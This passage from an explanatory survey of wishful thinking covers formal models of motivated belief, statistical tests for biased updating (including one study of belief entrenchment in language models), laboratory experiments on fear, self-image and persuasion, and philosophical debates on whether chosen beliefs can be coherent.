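The optimist's distortion and news both multiply the odds, so she reaches the same belief whether she distorts before or after learning something. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) examines which distortions have this property. The sales manager's distortion lacks it because she adds 0.1 to her probability. If news doubles the odds of renewal, she goes from 0.6 to 0.82 by adding 0.1 before updating, but to 0.85 by adding it afterwards.

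The bias of Mayraz's optimist depends only on what she has at stake and how uncertain she is. So unlike Brunnermeier and Parker's agent, she doesn't become more realistic when mistakes would do her more harm. High stakes make her more realistic only if they lead her to collect better information.

An investor's stakes can also grow because of her beliefs. Mayraz considers an investor with the same utility function and the same even-money bet as the gambler in the last section. Before investing, she has no interest in the outcome, so she correctly has credence 0.6 in winning and stakes 20% of her wealth. Once she has invested, she wants to win. With ψ = 1, her credence rises to 0.69, and if she may revise her stake, she raises it to 38%. This cuts her average growth from 0.020 to 0.001. If she could revise it again, she would stake 54%, and her average growth would fall to −0.053. Like the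 sales manager, she becomes more confident without any news, but only because her stake keeps changing. With ψ = 0.5, her stake would level off at 38%.

In another application, a criminal has an even chance of going to jail, jail is worth −1 to her, and ψ is again 1. Her credence that she will go to jail is 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.27. If jail becomes twice as bad, at −2, she wishes more strongly to avoid it, and her credence falls to 0.12. She now expects to lose only 0.24, so the harsher sentence deters her less. If the police instead doubled the odds of catching her, her expected loss would rise to 0.42. Mayraz notes that the result for harsher sentences assumes she is already a criminal. People who have never committed a crime have no stake in the police being ineffective, so a harsher sentence would deter them.

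### Changing one's mind about things one doesn't own

Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, looks for the pattern of choices that would reveal beliefs of this kind. His main axiom compares a prize that pays off in event A with one that pays off in event B. Suppose that a person prefers the first, and then acquires something that does better in every state in A than in any state in B. The axiom requires her to go on preferring the first. If she also maximises expected utility given what she owns, her credence in state s must be

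δ(u(f(s))) · μ(s),

where μ(s) is her credence when she owns nothing, u(f(s)) is the utility of her possession in that state, and δ is a function that never falls as utility rises. The function may be different for different possessions.

One of Kovach's examples is a driver who prefers an electric car to a petrol car until she inherits shares in an oil company. She then comes to think strict environmental rules are less likely, and prefers the petrol car. In standard theories of status quo bias, people stick too readily with what they have, but their ranking of other things doesn't change. This driver reverses her ranking of two cars she doesn't own. Choosing the petrol car also adds to her risk, since strict rules would hurt both her shares and her car.

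The model also predicts when people will ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose a ticket is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing, and owning it raises a person's credence in winning from 0.5 to 0.6. If she cares only about the average payout, she would pay $50 for the ticket but wouldn't sell it for less than $60. The model predicts no gap for a mug or a sure $50, because neither involves an uncertain outcome she could be optimistic about.

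Mayraz's optimists are a special case of this model. Kovach's general version also allows people whose beliefs are accurate unless an outcome is extremely good or bad, whereas Mayraz's formula distorts the odds whenever payoffs differ. Another special case moves credence only towards the states where the possession does best. To tell these apart, an observer needs at least three outcomes. Suppose that a ticket is equally likely to pay $0, $50 or $100, and that owning it doubles the odds of $100 relative to $0:

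| Payout | $0 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence without the ticket | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mayraz's owner | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Kovach's best-case owner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The best-case owner still regards $0 and $50 as equally likely, but Mayraz's doesn't.

Kovach also points out that in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, the best belief depends on the available actions, so offering someone an extra option may change which of the old ones she picks, even if she rejects the new one. In Kovach's own model, an option she rejects has no effect as long as her possessions stay the same.

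### Reading signals favourably

A person who buys a ticket in Mayraz's or Kovach's model becomes more optimistic immediately. Caplin and Leahy (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, study people whose beliefs change only when they receive information. Such a person chooses how to read each signal, then updates on her reading by Bayes's rule. She wants the highest subjective expected utility, less 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her reading and the correct one. If there are two states and she starts with credence 0.5 in each, her new odds on the good state are

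e^(θΔu) · r/(1 − r),

where Δu is how much better the good state is for her and r is the credence that a correct reading would give.

She multiplies the odds as before, but repeats this with every signal. Suppose the factor is 2 and she receives a series of worthless signals she didn't anticipate. A worthless signal has r = 0.5, so the first takes her credence from 0.5 to 0.67. Caplin and Leahy's general formula, which also covers unequal starting credences, gives 0.77 and 0.83 after the next two. Someone with the opposite stakes who sees the same signals goes to 0.33, 0.23 and 0.17. Each becomes more convinced of her own view, which psychologists call polarisation. Worthless signals don't affect Mayraz's optimists, and informative ones move the odds by the same factor for everyone.

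The order of the news also matters. Suppose one signal favours the good state with r = 0.7 and another favours the bad state equally strongly. After seeing both signals, a Bayesian is back at 0.5 and an optimist of Mayraz's kind is back at 0.67. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker ends up at 0.77 if the good news comes first and 0.81 if it comes last.

Caplin and Leahy also consider penalising people for distorting their final belief instead of each signal. This version yields a formula like Mayraz's, in which beliefs change as soon as payoffs do. It explains why people value things more once they own them, but makes polarisation harder to explain.

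### Why choices are not enough

Augias and Barreto (2020), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, apply the version with a penalty on the final belief to public health. If a preventive treatment costs 1 and a severe illness causes an untreated person a loss of 4, someone with accurate beliefs takes the treatment when her risk is above 25%. A wishful thinker with θ = 0.25 takes it only if the evidence puts her risk above 35%, because skipping it lets her look forward to staying well. An information campaign therefore needs stronger evidence to persuade her.

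But an observer who saw only her choices couldn't tell that her beliefs were wrong. In this model, the value of an action to her is

(1/θ) ln Σ p(s) · e^(θu(s)).

A person with accurate beliefs and an unusual taste for risk, who maximised the average of e^(θu), would make exactly the same choices as the wishful thinker. An observer can tell them apart only by asking what they believe. If the risk is 30% given the evidence, both skip the treatment, but the wishful thinker believes her own risk is about 14%.

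Once the observer has a record of credences, the simplest test is calibration. If the sales manager has credence 0.7 in many renewals and only 60% of them happen, she is overconfident. But the observer must test the events she wants separately from those she doesn't. Suppose she raises her credence in welcome events by 0.1 and lowers it by 0.1 in unwelcome ones. Her credences of 0.7 then include welcome events with a chance of 0.6 and unwelcome ones with a chance of 0.8. If there are equally many of each, 70% will happen, and she will appear calibrated.

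Calibration can show that a belief is too optimistic, but not how it came to be so. For that, the observer has to watch beliefs change. Suppose that a good and a bad outcome are equally likely and that a person acquires a stake in the good one. She then sees either a worthless signal or one that is right 70% of the time. With a bonus of 0.2 for the manager and a factor of 2 in the other models, her credence in the good outcome is:

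| | After acquiring the stake | After a worthless signal | After good news | After bad news | Average after good or bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Manager judging by the evidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mayraz's optimist | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

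Good news raises the wishful thinker's credence by 0.32, while equally strong bad news lowers it by only 0.04. Mayraz's optimist appears to respond more to bad news, with a rise of 0.16 and a fall of 0.21, but any Bayesian who started at 0.67 would make the same changes. An observer should therefore compare odds rather than changes in credence. Good news multiplies the optimist's odds by 7/3 and bad news divides them by 7/3, as Bayes's rule requires.

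Even so, her reactions can look strange. In another of Mayraz's examples, a merger may or may not matter to a manager's promotion, and whether it matters has no bearing on whether it will succeed. She gains 1 if the merger matters and succeeds, loses 1 if it matters and fails, and gets 0 if it doesn't matter. If all four combinations are equally likely and ψ = ln 2, her credence in success is 2/3. It rises to 4/5 when she learns that the merger matters. If she learns instead that the merger has failed, her credence that it mattered falls from 5/9 to 1/3.

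### Predictable changes of mind

A Bayesian can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. For the walker at her curtains, clouds and a clear sky were equally likely. Clouds would raise her credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.6, and a clear sky would lower it to 0.2, so on average it would stay at 0.4. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. If an observer can predict which way someone's credence will move, that person either isn't updating correctly or started with the wrong expectations.

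In the last table, the wishful thinker's credence rises from 0.50 to 0.64 on average when informative news arrives. The optimist's falls from 0.67 to 0.64, because she expects good news 57% of the time and gets it only 50% of the time. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists tend to drift downward for the same reason. The sales manager who judges by the evidence doesn't drift, although her credence is always too high. The test would miss her bias, and only checking her calibration would reveal it. If she instead judged by her latest credence each time, it would rise by 0.1 at every review until it reached 1.

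He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a regression:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence + error.

For a Bayesian, β₀ and β₁ should both be zero. He and colleagues use β₁ as their score. A positive value, which they call belief entrenchment, means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. They measured it in language models' reasoning about forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, using another model to rate the confidence expressed at the start and end of each answer. They found entrenchment in most settings, and where the right answers were known, stronger entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores.

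However, the slope β₁ is a poor measure of wishful thinking. If a credence rises by 0.1 from any starting point, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in β₀. People can also become entrenched in a belief without wanting it to be true. In Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, some agents treat a signal as more reliable if it fits what they already think. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, but such an agent treats expected signals as 80% reliable and surprising ones as 60% reliable. If she correctly starts at 0.6, she will move to 0.86 after an expected signal or 0.5 after a surprising one, and her average credence will be 0.69. If she starts at 0.4, her average will be 0.31.

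Another test compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much her uncertainty falls. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains the method, which comes from Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence q, and uncertainty is q(1 − q). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. The walker's credence moves up or down by 0.2, so her movement is 0.04. Her uncertainty either stays at 0.24 or falls to 0.16, an average fall of 0.04. When the sales manager's credence rises from 0.6 to 1 in four equal steps, her movement is also 0.04, but her uncertainty falls by 0.24. Real evidence would typically produce far more movement before she became certain.

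Random errors in stated credences can distort these results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that independent errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the measured movement at every step. If the errors are typically about 0.05, four steps add 0.02, which is half the walker's total. Errors also push β₁ below zero, because an answer that was too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one.

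Distrust can also make credences drift. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses people who suspect that a source may not work as described. Suppose a patient has credence 0.5 that she will recover, and her doctor faithfully reports a test that is right 80% of the time. She thinks it equally likely that he is a pessimist who gives bad news 80% of the time, whatever the test shows. Good news then raises her credence to 0.71, while bad news lowers it only to 0.38. Since he is in fact faithful, she will hear each half the time, so her credence rises to 0.55 on average, even though her hopes play no part in the calculation. An observer could distinguish distrust from wishful thinking by comparing her with someone who has the same suspicions but wants the opposite outcome. Wishful thinking would move their credences in opposite directions, but distrust would move both in the same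 direction.

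## What experiments on people have found

Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in 2013 that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, are often optimistic about their chances and reluctant to take the genetic test. This may be wishful thinking, or the optimists may have had reasons for hope that the researchers couldn't see. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by giving people the same evidence, changing only what they have at stake, and checking whether their beliefs differ.

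### Patterns that people fear

In the shock experiment in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), a participant saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. She knew beforehand that one tilt was dangerous and the other safe. If the patch tilted the dangerous way, she had a one in three chance of getting a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Her answer had no effect on the shock, and she could earn money by getting the tilt right, so her best strategy was to report what she saw.

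A wishful thinker leans towards the harmless answer, so she is more accurate when the patch is harmless than when it is dangerous. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the difference between the two accuracies. They kept switching which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a difference.

They also ran three online experiments in which participants received money and risked losing part of it whenever the dangerous pattern appeared. One used the same striped patch. In another, participants saw eight patches over four seconds and judged which way they leaned overall. In the last, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

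| Task | Threat | Participants | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| One patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 |
| Eight patches | Losing £1 | 426 | 4.3 |
| Red and blue dots | Losing £1 | 407 | 8.5 |

All four effects are too large to be plausibly due to chance, and Engelmann and colleagues found the shock effect again when they repeated that experiment with 50 people. On average, participants correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Given 100 patterns of each kind, they would have labeled about 108 of the 200 patterns as harmless.

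The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest. Greater difficulty increased the bias in the other three experiments too. Similarly, most of the models in the last two sections imply that wishes have little effect on beliefs when the evidence is clear.

Participants showed the bias even when they appeared to understand that answering "harmless" would not protect them, so confusion alone probably doesn't explain the results. Afterwards, 81% of the online participants correctly said that only the pattern determined their losses. Their bias was 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the others, and the difference could easily be chance.

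Fear does not seem to have simply made people's answers more random. If it had, accuracy should have dropped most on easy dangerous patterns, because people can be surest that they have seen one, but the effect was weakest there. On trials with no threat, accuracy was between that for harmless and dangerous patterns, as one would expect if people lean toward one answer when they are afraid rather than guess more often.

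Different starting beliefs can't explain the results either, since each tilt was the dangerous one at some point for every participant. In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were. A Bayesian's average credence that she had seen the dangerous tilt should have been 50%, the true frequency. The participants' average was 48.6%, a small departure in the direction they would have wished.

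### Paying people to be accurate

If people weigh the comfort of a belief against its cost, paying them more for accuracy should make them less biased. Engelmann and colleagues give a model of this. Their payments for stated confidence worked like the randomly priced tickets in the first section, so a person whose stated credence is off by d loses d²/2 of the prize M on average. Suppose that lowering her credence in the dangerous pattern by d spares her kd worth of dread, and that deceiving herself takes mental effort worth λd². She then does best by choosing d to maximise

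kd − (M/2)d² − λd², which gives d = k/(M + 2λ).

This is the sales manager's constant shift in probability, with an added penalty for effort. If the effort is negligible, a prize 20 times as large should reduce the bias to a twentieth of its size.

Engelmann and colleagues found no such effect. When they raised the prize in the shock experiment from €1 to €20, the bias fell by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. When they raised the bonus in the online version of the same task from £0.10 to £8, the bias rose from 16.6 to 17.0 points. Participants took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when more money was at stake, so they did care about it. When the pattern was dangerous and the bonus was £8, the bias cost them about £0.87 on average, roughly what they would earn in ten minutes on the recruitment platform.

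Even if λ is so large that M hardly matters, under the formula the bias should still be proportional to k, the dread that the belief relieves. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 raised average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, again possibly by chance.

A higher bonus did reduce bias for some people in the dot task, where effort brings better evidence. About half of the participants said they never counted the dots. They were right 73% of the time, and the higher bonus didn't reduce their bias. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, the higher bonus reduced the bias. Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a different model, in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence,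 but not beyond it.

These results count against the idea that people fine-tune their beliefs as Brunnermeier and Parker's gambler does. In Mayraz's theory, a bias depends on the stakes but not on how harmful mistakes would be. This theory fits the results for bonuses better, but the experiment with larger losses gives it little support.

Other experimenters have mostly found that paying people for accuracy doesn't eliminate their optimism. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, but the fans were still too optimistic about their own teams.

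### Hoping for gains

Most earlier laboratory work promised people something good instead of threatening them, and the results were weak. Mayraz ran an experiment in which some participants profited from high prices and others from low ones, and found that their predictions were biased towards the prices they wanted. Samir Huseynov, Mykel Taylor and Charles Martinez could not replicate this and found the opposite bias. Alexander Coutts looked for wishful thinking in three tasks and found it in one. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that wishes affect which outcome people predict, but not the probabilities they state.

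Engelmann and colleagues tested the difference between gains and losses directly with 600 new participants. Half started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time the bad pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time the good pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8. The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The second group was about 5 points more accurate on the patterns that brought no gain, which suggests slight pessimism.

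The pessimists may have been insuring themselves, since someone who answers "no gain" may at least earn the accuracy bonus if she misses the gain. In line with this, the pessimism nearly disappeared among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. But the bonus was only £1 for one randomly chosen trial, so this insurance was worth very little. The first group also reported more anxiety, and the second more excitement. Engelmann and colleagues think fear is the more likely cause of the bias, although they did not vary anxiety separately from the framing.

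### News about one's own intelligence and looks

A flattering belief can also be pleasant in itself, whatever it implies about the future. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) asked people for their credences about their rank in a group of ten for intelligence or attractiveness, then told them whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member. People followed Bayes's rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their responses were much less predictable and they paid little attention to how strong the evidence was. The difference disappeared when the ranks were meaningless numbers.

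Markus Möbius and three co-authors tracked 656 students who had taken an IQ quiz. Each student received four signals about whether she had scored in the top half, each correct 75% of the time. The students changed their beliefs only about 35% as much as Bayes's rule requires, and about 15% more after good news than after bad. The overall underreaction is much larger than the difference between good and bad news, and it has no obvious connection to wishful thinking. People who don't know how to combine probabilities, or who don't quite trust the signals, would also react too little.

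Starting credences need careful handling in such experiments. Suppose that several students correctly apply Bayes's rule to a signal that is right 75% of the time:

| Starting credence | After good news | After bad news | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

A researcher who compared only the sizes of the changes would think the first student favoured good news and the last favoured bad news. This problem affects a well-known series of experiments by Tali Sharot and colleagues, in which participants estimated their own risk of misfortunes such as burglary or cancer, learned how common these were, and then revised their estimates. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Punit Shah and others replied that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce this pattern,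 and in 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues found the same asymmetry with neutral life events. Defenders of the effect answer that it remains when they compare each change with the one Bayes's rule would require.

In *Good news and bad news are still news*, Coutts (2018) compared how participants reacted to news about their ability, news about money and news that didn't matter to them. They reacted too little overall and gave more weight to bad news than to good. The same pattern appeared when the news didn't matter to them, so their wishes can't have been the cause. Without this neutral condition, the result might have looked like defensive pessimism.

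Barron (*Belief updating*, 2021) avoided the problem of starting credences by assigning them. Participants updated from probabilities of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. For some, one outcome paid more than the other, so signals could be good or bad news. For others, the stakes were equal. Barron found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news, and average updating was close to Bayes's rule. Individuals varied a lot, but he found no sizeable group who consistently favoured good news. His result concerns only money, so it doesn't contradict Eil and Rao's.

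### When the truth will come out

People may deceive themselves less if they expect to learn the truth soon, because a flattering belief then brings little pleasure and risks disappointment. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution*, tested this with 200 students at a German university. They took an IQ test, gave credences about their rank in a group of four, and received good or bad news. Half of them knew that they would learn their true rank at the end of the experiment, and half knew that they would not. Drobner then measured how much students' estimates of their rank changed for each unit of change that Bayes's rule required:

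| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Rank never revealed | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Rank revealed at the end | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Perfect updating would give 1 in every case. Only the students who would never learn their rank responded very differently to the two kinds of news.

Like Eil and Rao's participants, the first group took bad news into account but were insensitive to its strength. The 0.08 measures only their sensitivity to its strength. The same regression implies that they lowered their estimates by about a third of a rank whether Bayes's rule required a small change or a large one. After all the news, their average estimate was 2.38, compared with 2.42 under Bayes's rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Wishful thinking could cause this insensitivity, but so could distress that makes it hard to think.

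Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced Drobner's figures exactly. When they excluded students who had made basic errors in updating, several of the main estimates lost statistical significance. The smaller sample might explain this, or confusion about probabilities might have accounted for part of the effect. The central comparison is not very precise even in the full sample, where the gap between good and bad news is 0.59 in one group and −0.12 in the other. The difference between these gaps is about 0.70, with a standard error of 0.39 (calculated from the published standard errors), which falls slightly short of the usual standard for significance.

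Among students who would never learn their rank, those who had received good news also rated the IQ test as more important for their studies and careers, by about one point on a seven-point scale. People can evidently protect their self-image by changing their minds about what matters instead of about how well they did.

Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, examined a case between Drobner's two. Their participants took a reasoning test, received noisy signals about their rank, and learned the truth four weeks later. They gave unfavourable signals less weight than favourable ones. The delay may have left them enough time to enjoy a flattering belief, as Gollier and Muermann's model of disappointment suggests. But not every kind of self-deception needs a long wait, since Engelmann and colleagues' participants leaned towards the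 harmless pattern when the shock was at most eight seconds away.

### How bad news fades

An unbiased reaction to bad news may not last. Florian Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an IQ test and measured their beliefs either immediately or a month later. At first, good and bad news had similar effects. A month later, good news still affected people's beliefs, but the effect of bad news had largely worn off, and people who had received bad news remembered their feedback less accurately than those who had received good news.

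Ordinary forgetting would affect both kinds of news, so it can't explain the difference alone. People might think and talk more about their successes, which would strengthen those memories without any attempt at self-deception. But Zimmermann also found that paying people to recall their feedback reduced the bias, so at least some of the bad news was still in memory. This fits with the dot task, because trying harder to remember can produce better evidence, as counting dots can, unlike looking harder at a patch that has already vanished.

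Cordes and colleagues also found selective memory, but only among participants who thought the test measured something important about them. In *Motivated Procrastination* (2024), the same three economists gave people four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length. When the experiment left more room for self-deception, participants became more optimistic about the work ahead and put more of it off. The economists traced this optimism to memory. The results support Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation of procrastination.

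### Believing in order to persuade

Confidence can also be rewarded because it convinces other people. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested this in two experiments with 688 people in total. After participants completed a difficult intelligence task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others in a short conversation that they had done well. All participants then privately stated how well they thought they had done. Those who had been told about the conversation were more overconfident than the rest.

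Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave people noisy feedback, which by chance made some participants more confident. These participants were then more persuasive, so confidence was rewarded even though it couldn't change anyone's score.

However, the participants may not have been trying to believe anything. Somebody preparing to argue that she did well will think of the questions she answered easily, and may become more confident simply because those questions are on her mind. Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele later found similar self-persuasion in competitive debating, where speakers have to defend a side they did not choose. Higher pay for accuracy didn't reduce it, which again suggests that people were not weighing the benefits of a belief against its drawbacks.

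### Where the balance lies

People do not distort every belief that would please them. The more than 1,500 participants in one experiment placed no extra trust in good news about cancer survival, other people's happiness or infant mortality. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias even a third as large as those found for politics and people's own performance. Most people surveyed expected good news on such subjects to make them happier but not to distort their judgment.

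The evidence for biased updating is stronger when the news is about oneself. Students updated optimistically about their own IQ scores if they had just read that IQ tests predict later productivity, but not if they had read that the tests are invalid. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, included a control condition designed to isolate the distortion and found a strong asymmetry between responses to good and bad news.

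But several researchers have looked for this bias and not found it. In 2023, Quentin Cavalan, Vincent de Gardelle and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud replicated and extended an earlier experiment on people's beliefs about their absolute scores, and reported no evidence of biased updating. In 2024, Giovanni Burro and Alessandro Castagnetti also reported no evidence of it in strategic interactions.

Some of the disagreement may come from how clearly experimenters deliver the news. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021) gave some participants bad news as a red sign that read "You are in the bottom half" and others a grey sign with only three dots, which meant the same thing in context. A Bayesian would treat the two signs alike, but people reacted less to the grey one. They showed no such difference when the news was unrelated to their ability. As with the striped patches, people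 seem to need some ambiguity before their wishes can affect what they believe.

The evidence is strongest that people think wishfully about outcomes they fear when the information they have is ambiguous. Engelmann and colleagues found this in every task they tried and ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations, though the evidence would be stronger if other laboratories repeated their work. There is also reasonable evidence that people forget bad news about themselves, and that they become more confident when they need to persuade someone. It is much less certain that people react less to bad news than to good news when they first receive it. That bias is modest where it appears, and its size depends on the topic, the control condition and which participants the researchers exclude.

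Averages also hide large differences between people. In Engelmann and colleagues' online experiments with losses, participants' bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, so the differences were not just noise. Most participants leaned towards the harmless pattern, but some consistently leaned towards the dangerous one. Subtracting the average bias from everyone's stated probabilities would make those pessimists' probabilities less accurate.

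## Whether chosen beliefs can be coherent

Experiments can show that people lean towards comforting beliefs, but not whether someone could adopt such beliefs as a policy and still be rational by her own standards. Two of those standards come from probability theory: her credences should be coherent at any one time, and they should change only by conditionalisation. If she meets both, a chosen belief may still lose her money, make her less accurate or reduce her self-knowledge, but its benefits may outweigh these losses.

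### Two probabilities for one event

A person needs an accurate belief in order to choose a false one well. Brunnermeier and Parker's gambler does best with a credence of 0.824 in winning only because her true chance is 0.6. If she used both numbers to price a ticket that pays $100 if she wins, she would buy it for $82.40 and sell it for $60.

Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this conflict by leaving the agent with only the chosen probabilities, which determine both what she looks forward to and what she does. In slides from 2006, they call this "no split personality" and add that the subjective probabilities are fixed "once and forever", so Bayes's rule holds from then on.

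It matters that the gambler chooses only once. Suppose she has chosen a credence of 0.824 and, before betting, sees a report that is 1.5 times as likely if she is going to lose as if she is going to win. The report lowers her true chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. If she conditionalises, her odds fall by a third and her credence becomes 0.757. If she could choose again, she would adopt 0.5, the best belief when the chance is even, and not bet. She would be slightly better off, but her credence would have fallen further than conditionalising would lower it. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model she has no need to choose again, because her original choice also sets what she will believe after every possible report.

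The same slides mention a common complaint that if people can have different priors, anything goes. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory avoids much of this complaint because it uses a formula to pick the priors.

So the two sets of probabilities don't violate probability theory, provided that no one uses both for the same purpose. The drawback is that the agent can't choose her own probabilities, because she would have to know the true chance to do so.

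### Knowing why one believes

In *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to a LessWrong commenter who said he had deliberately chosen to believe in God, and that his choice had no effect on whether God exists. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could keep believing something after realising the belief had no connection with the facts. Mennen's defence of fixed points relies on a similar idea.

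Yudkowsky concedes that people often fail to take this step. One explanation he offers is that they mistake a good feeling about a belief for the belief itself. He recommends that people tell themselves they can't get away with self-deception, because believing this makes it harder to deceive themselves. A reader objected that this advice is useless to people who are already immune to self-deception and asks everyone else to lie to themselves.

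In the comments, Yudkowsky limits his claim to deliberate self-deception. He also allows beliefs that come true because someone holds them, such as the belief that one will keep going through adversity, but only if the person already has enough potential that believing it would make it true. This condition is close to requiring a fixed point, meaning a belief that is accurate once it is held, and it excludes a commenter's belief in God.

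People may also merely suspect that they have deceived themselves. Suppose a patient has credence 0.9 in her recovery, but thinks there is a one in three chance that a hypnotist gave her this confidence and that her evidence supports only 0.6. Taking the suspicion into account, she should lower her credence to

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The suspicion has reduced the patient's extra confidence by a third. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, doubts like this seem to threaten incoherence, because a person is using her judgment to criticise her judgment. The patient's calculation is consistent, though, because she treats her own confidence as evidence that may be unreliable, as she would treat a doctor's.

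She could protect her belief by knowing less about her own mind. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that everyone lacks some of this knowledge, since nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if a person can always know that it holds when it does. Isaacs and Levinstein deny that credences are luminous, and they show how people can lose money because their credences are not.

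In their example, Jane has credence 1/2 that it will rain, but she is only 50% confident that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. Her expected gain is

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50,

so ordinary decision theory tells her to accept. But her credence is 1/2, so she is bound to lose.

A standard Dutch book guarantees a loss in every possible world. Jane's bet is not one, because she would win it in a world where she had a different credence in rain. Carr describes a test proposed by Briggs, under which a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose overall in every possible world, including worlds where no one would accept it. Jane's bet does not meet this condition, so her credences can be perfectly coherent.

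Isaacs and Levinstein respond by changing the decision theory. Their "self-confident" version evaluates each act using the agent's credences conditional on the credences, utilities and options she actually has. Given that Jane's credence in rain is 1/2, the bet loses $1, so on this theory she should refuse it. Jane may not be able to tell that she should, because she doesn't know her own credence. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but reply that people who don't fully know their own minds will sometimes find any decision theory hard to follow.

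*Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* argues that even someone who is badly wrong about her own beliefs need not be open to a sure loss, as long as she relates her credences to her opinions about those credences in the right way. Uncertainty about one's beliefs can even be an advantage, for example to someone who suspects she has an implicit bias. This need not contradict Isaacs and Levinstein, because Jane's loss is certain only given the credences she actually has.

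A person can therefore hide a chosen belief from her own scrutiny without violating probability theory. But she becomes less able to correct it, and if she doesn't know how confident she is, she may accept bets about herself that she can't win.

### A sentence about one's own credence

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality can sometimes require incoherent credences. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, explains his argument using a sentence like this one:

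X: My credence in X is below 1/2.

X is true if and only if the person's credence in X is below 1/2. This is like the case where Alice's boss promoted her if and only if her credence that she would be promoted was below 1/2, except that Caie also counts the accuracy of the person's credence in not-X.

If her credences are coherent, they are q in X and 1 − q in not-X. When q is at least 1/2, X is false and each credence has a Brier penalty of q², for a total of 2q². When q is below 1/2, X is true and the total is 2(1 − q)². The lowest possible total is 0.5, at q = 1/2. But X says nothing about her credence in not-X, so she can do better by setting that credence separately:

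| Credence in X | Credence in not-X | X is | Penalty for X | Penalty for not-X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | true | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | false | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With credence 1/2 in X and 1 in not-X, she halves the penalty, and no other pair does as well. These credences add up to 1.5, so they violate probability theory. She would pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if X is true and $100 for a ticket worth $100 if X is false, so she would lose $50 either way.

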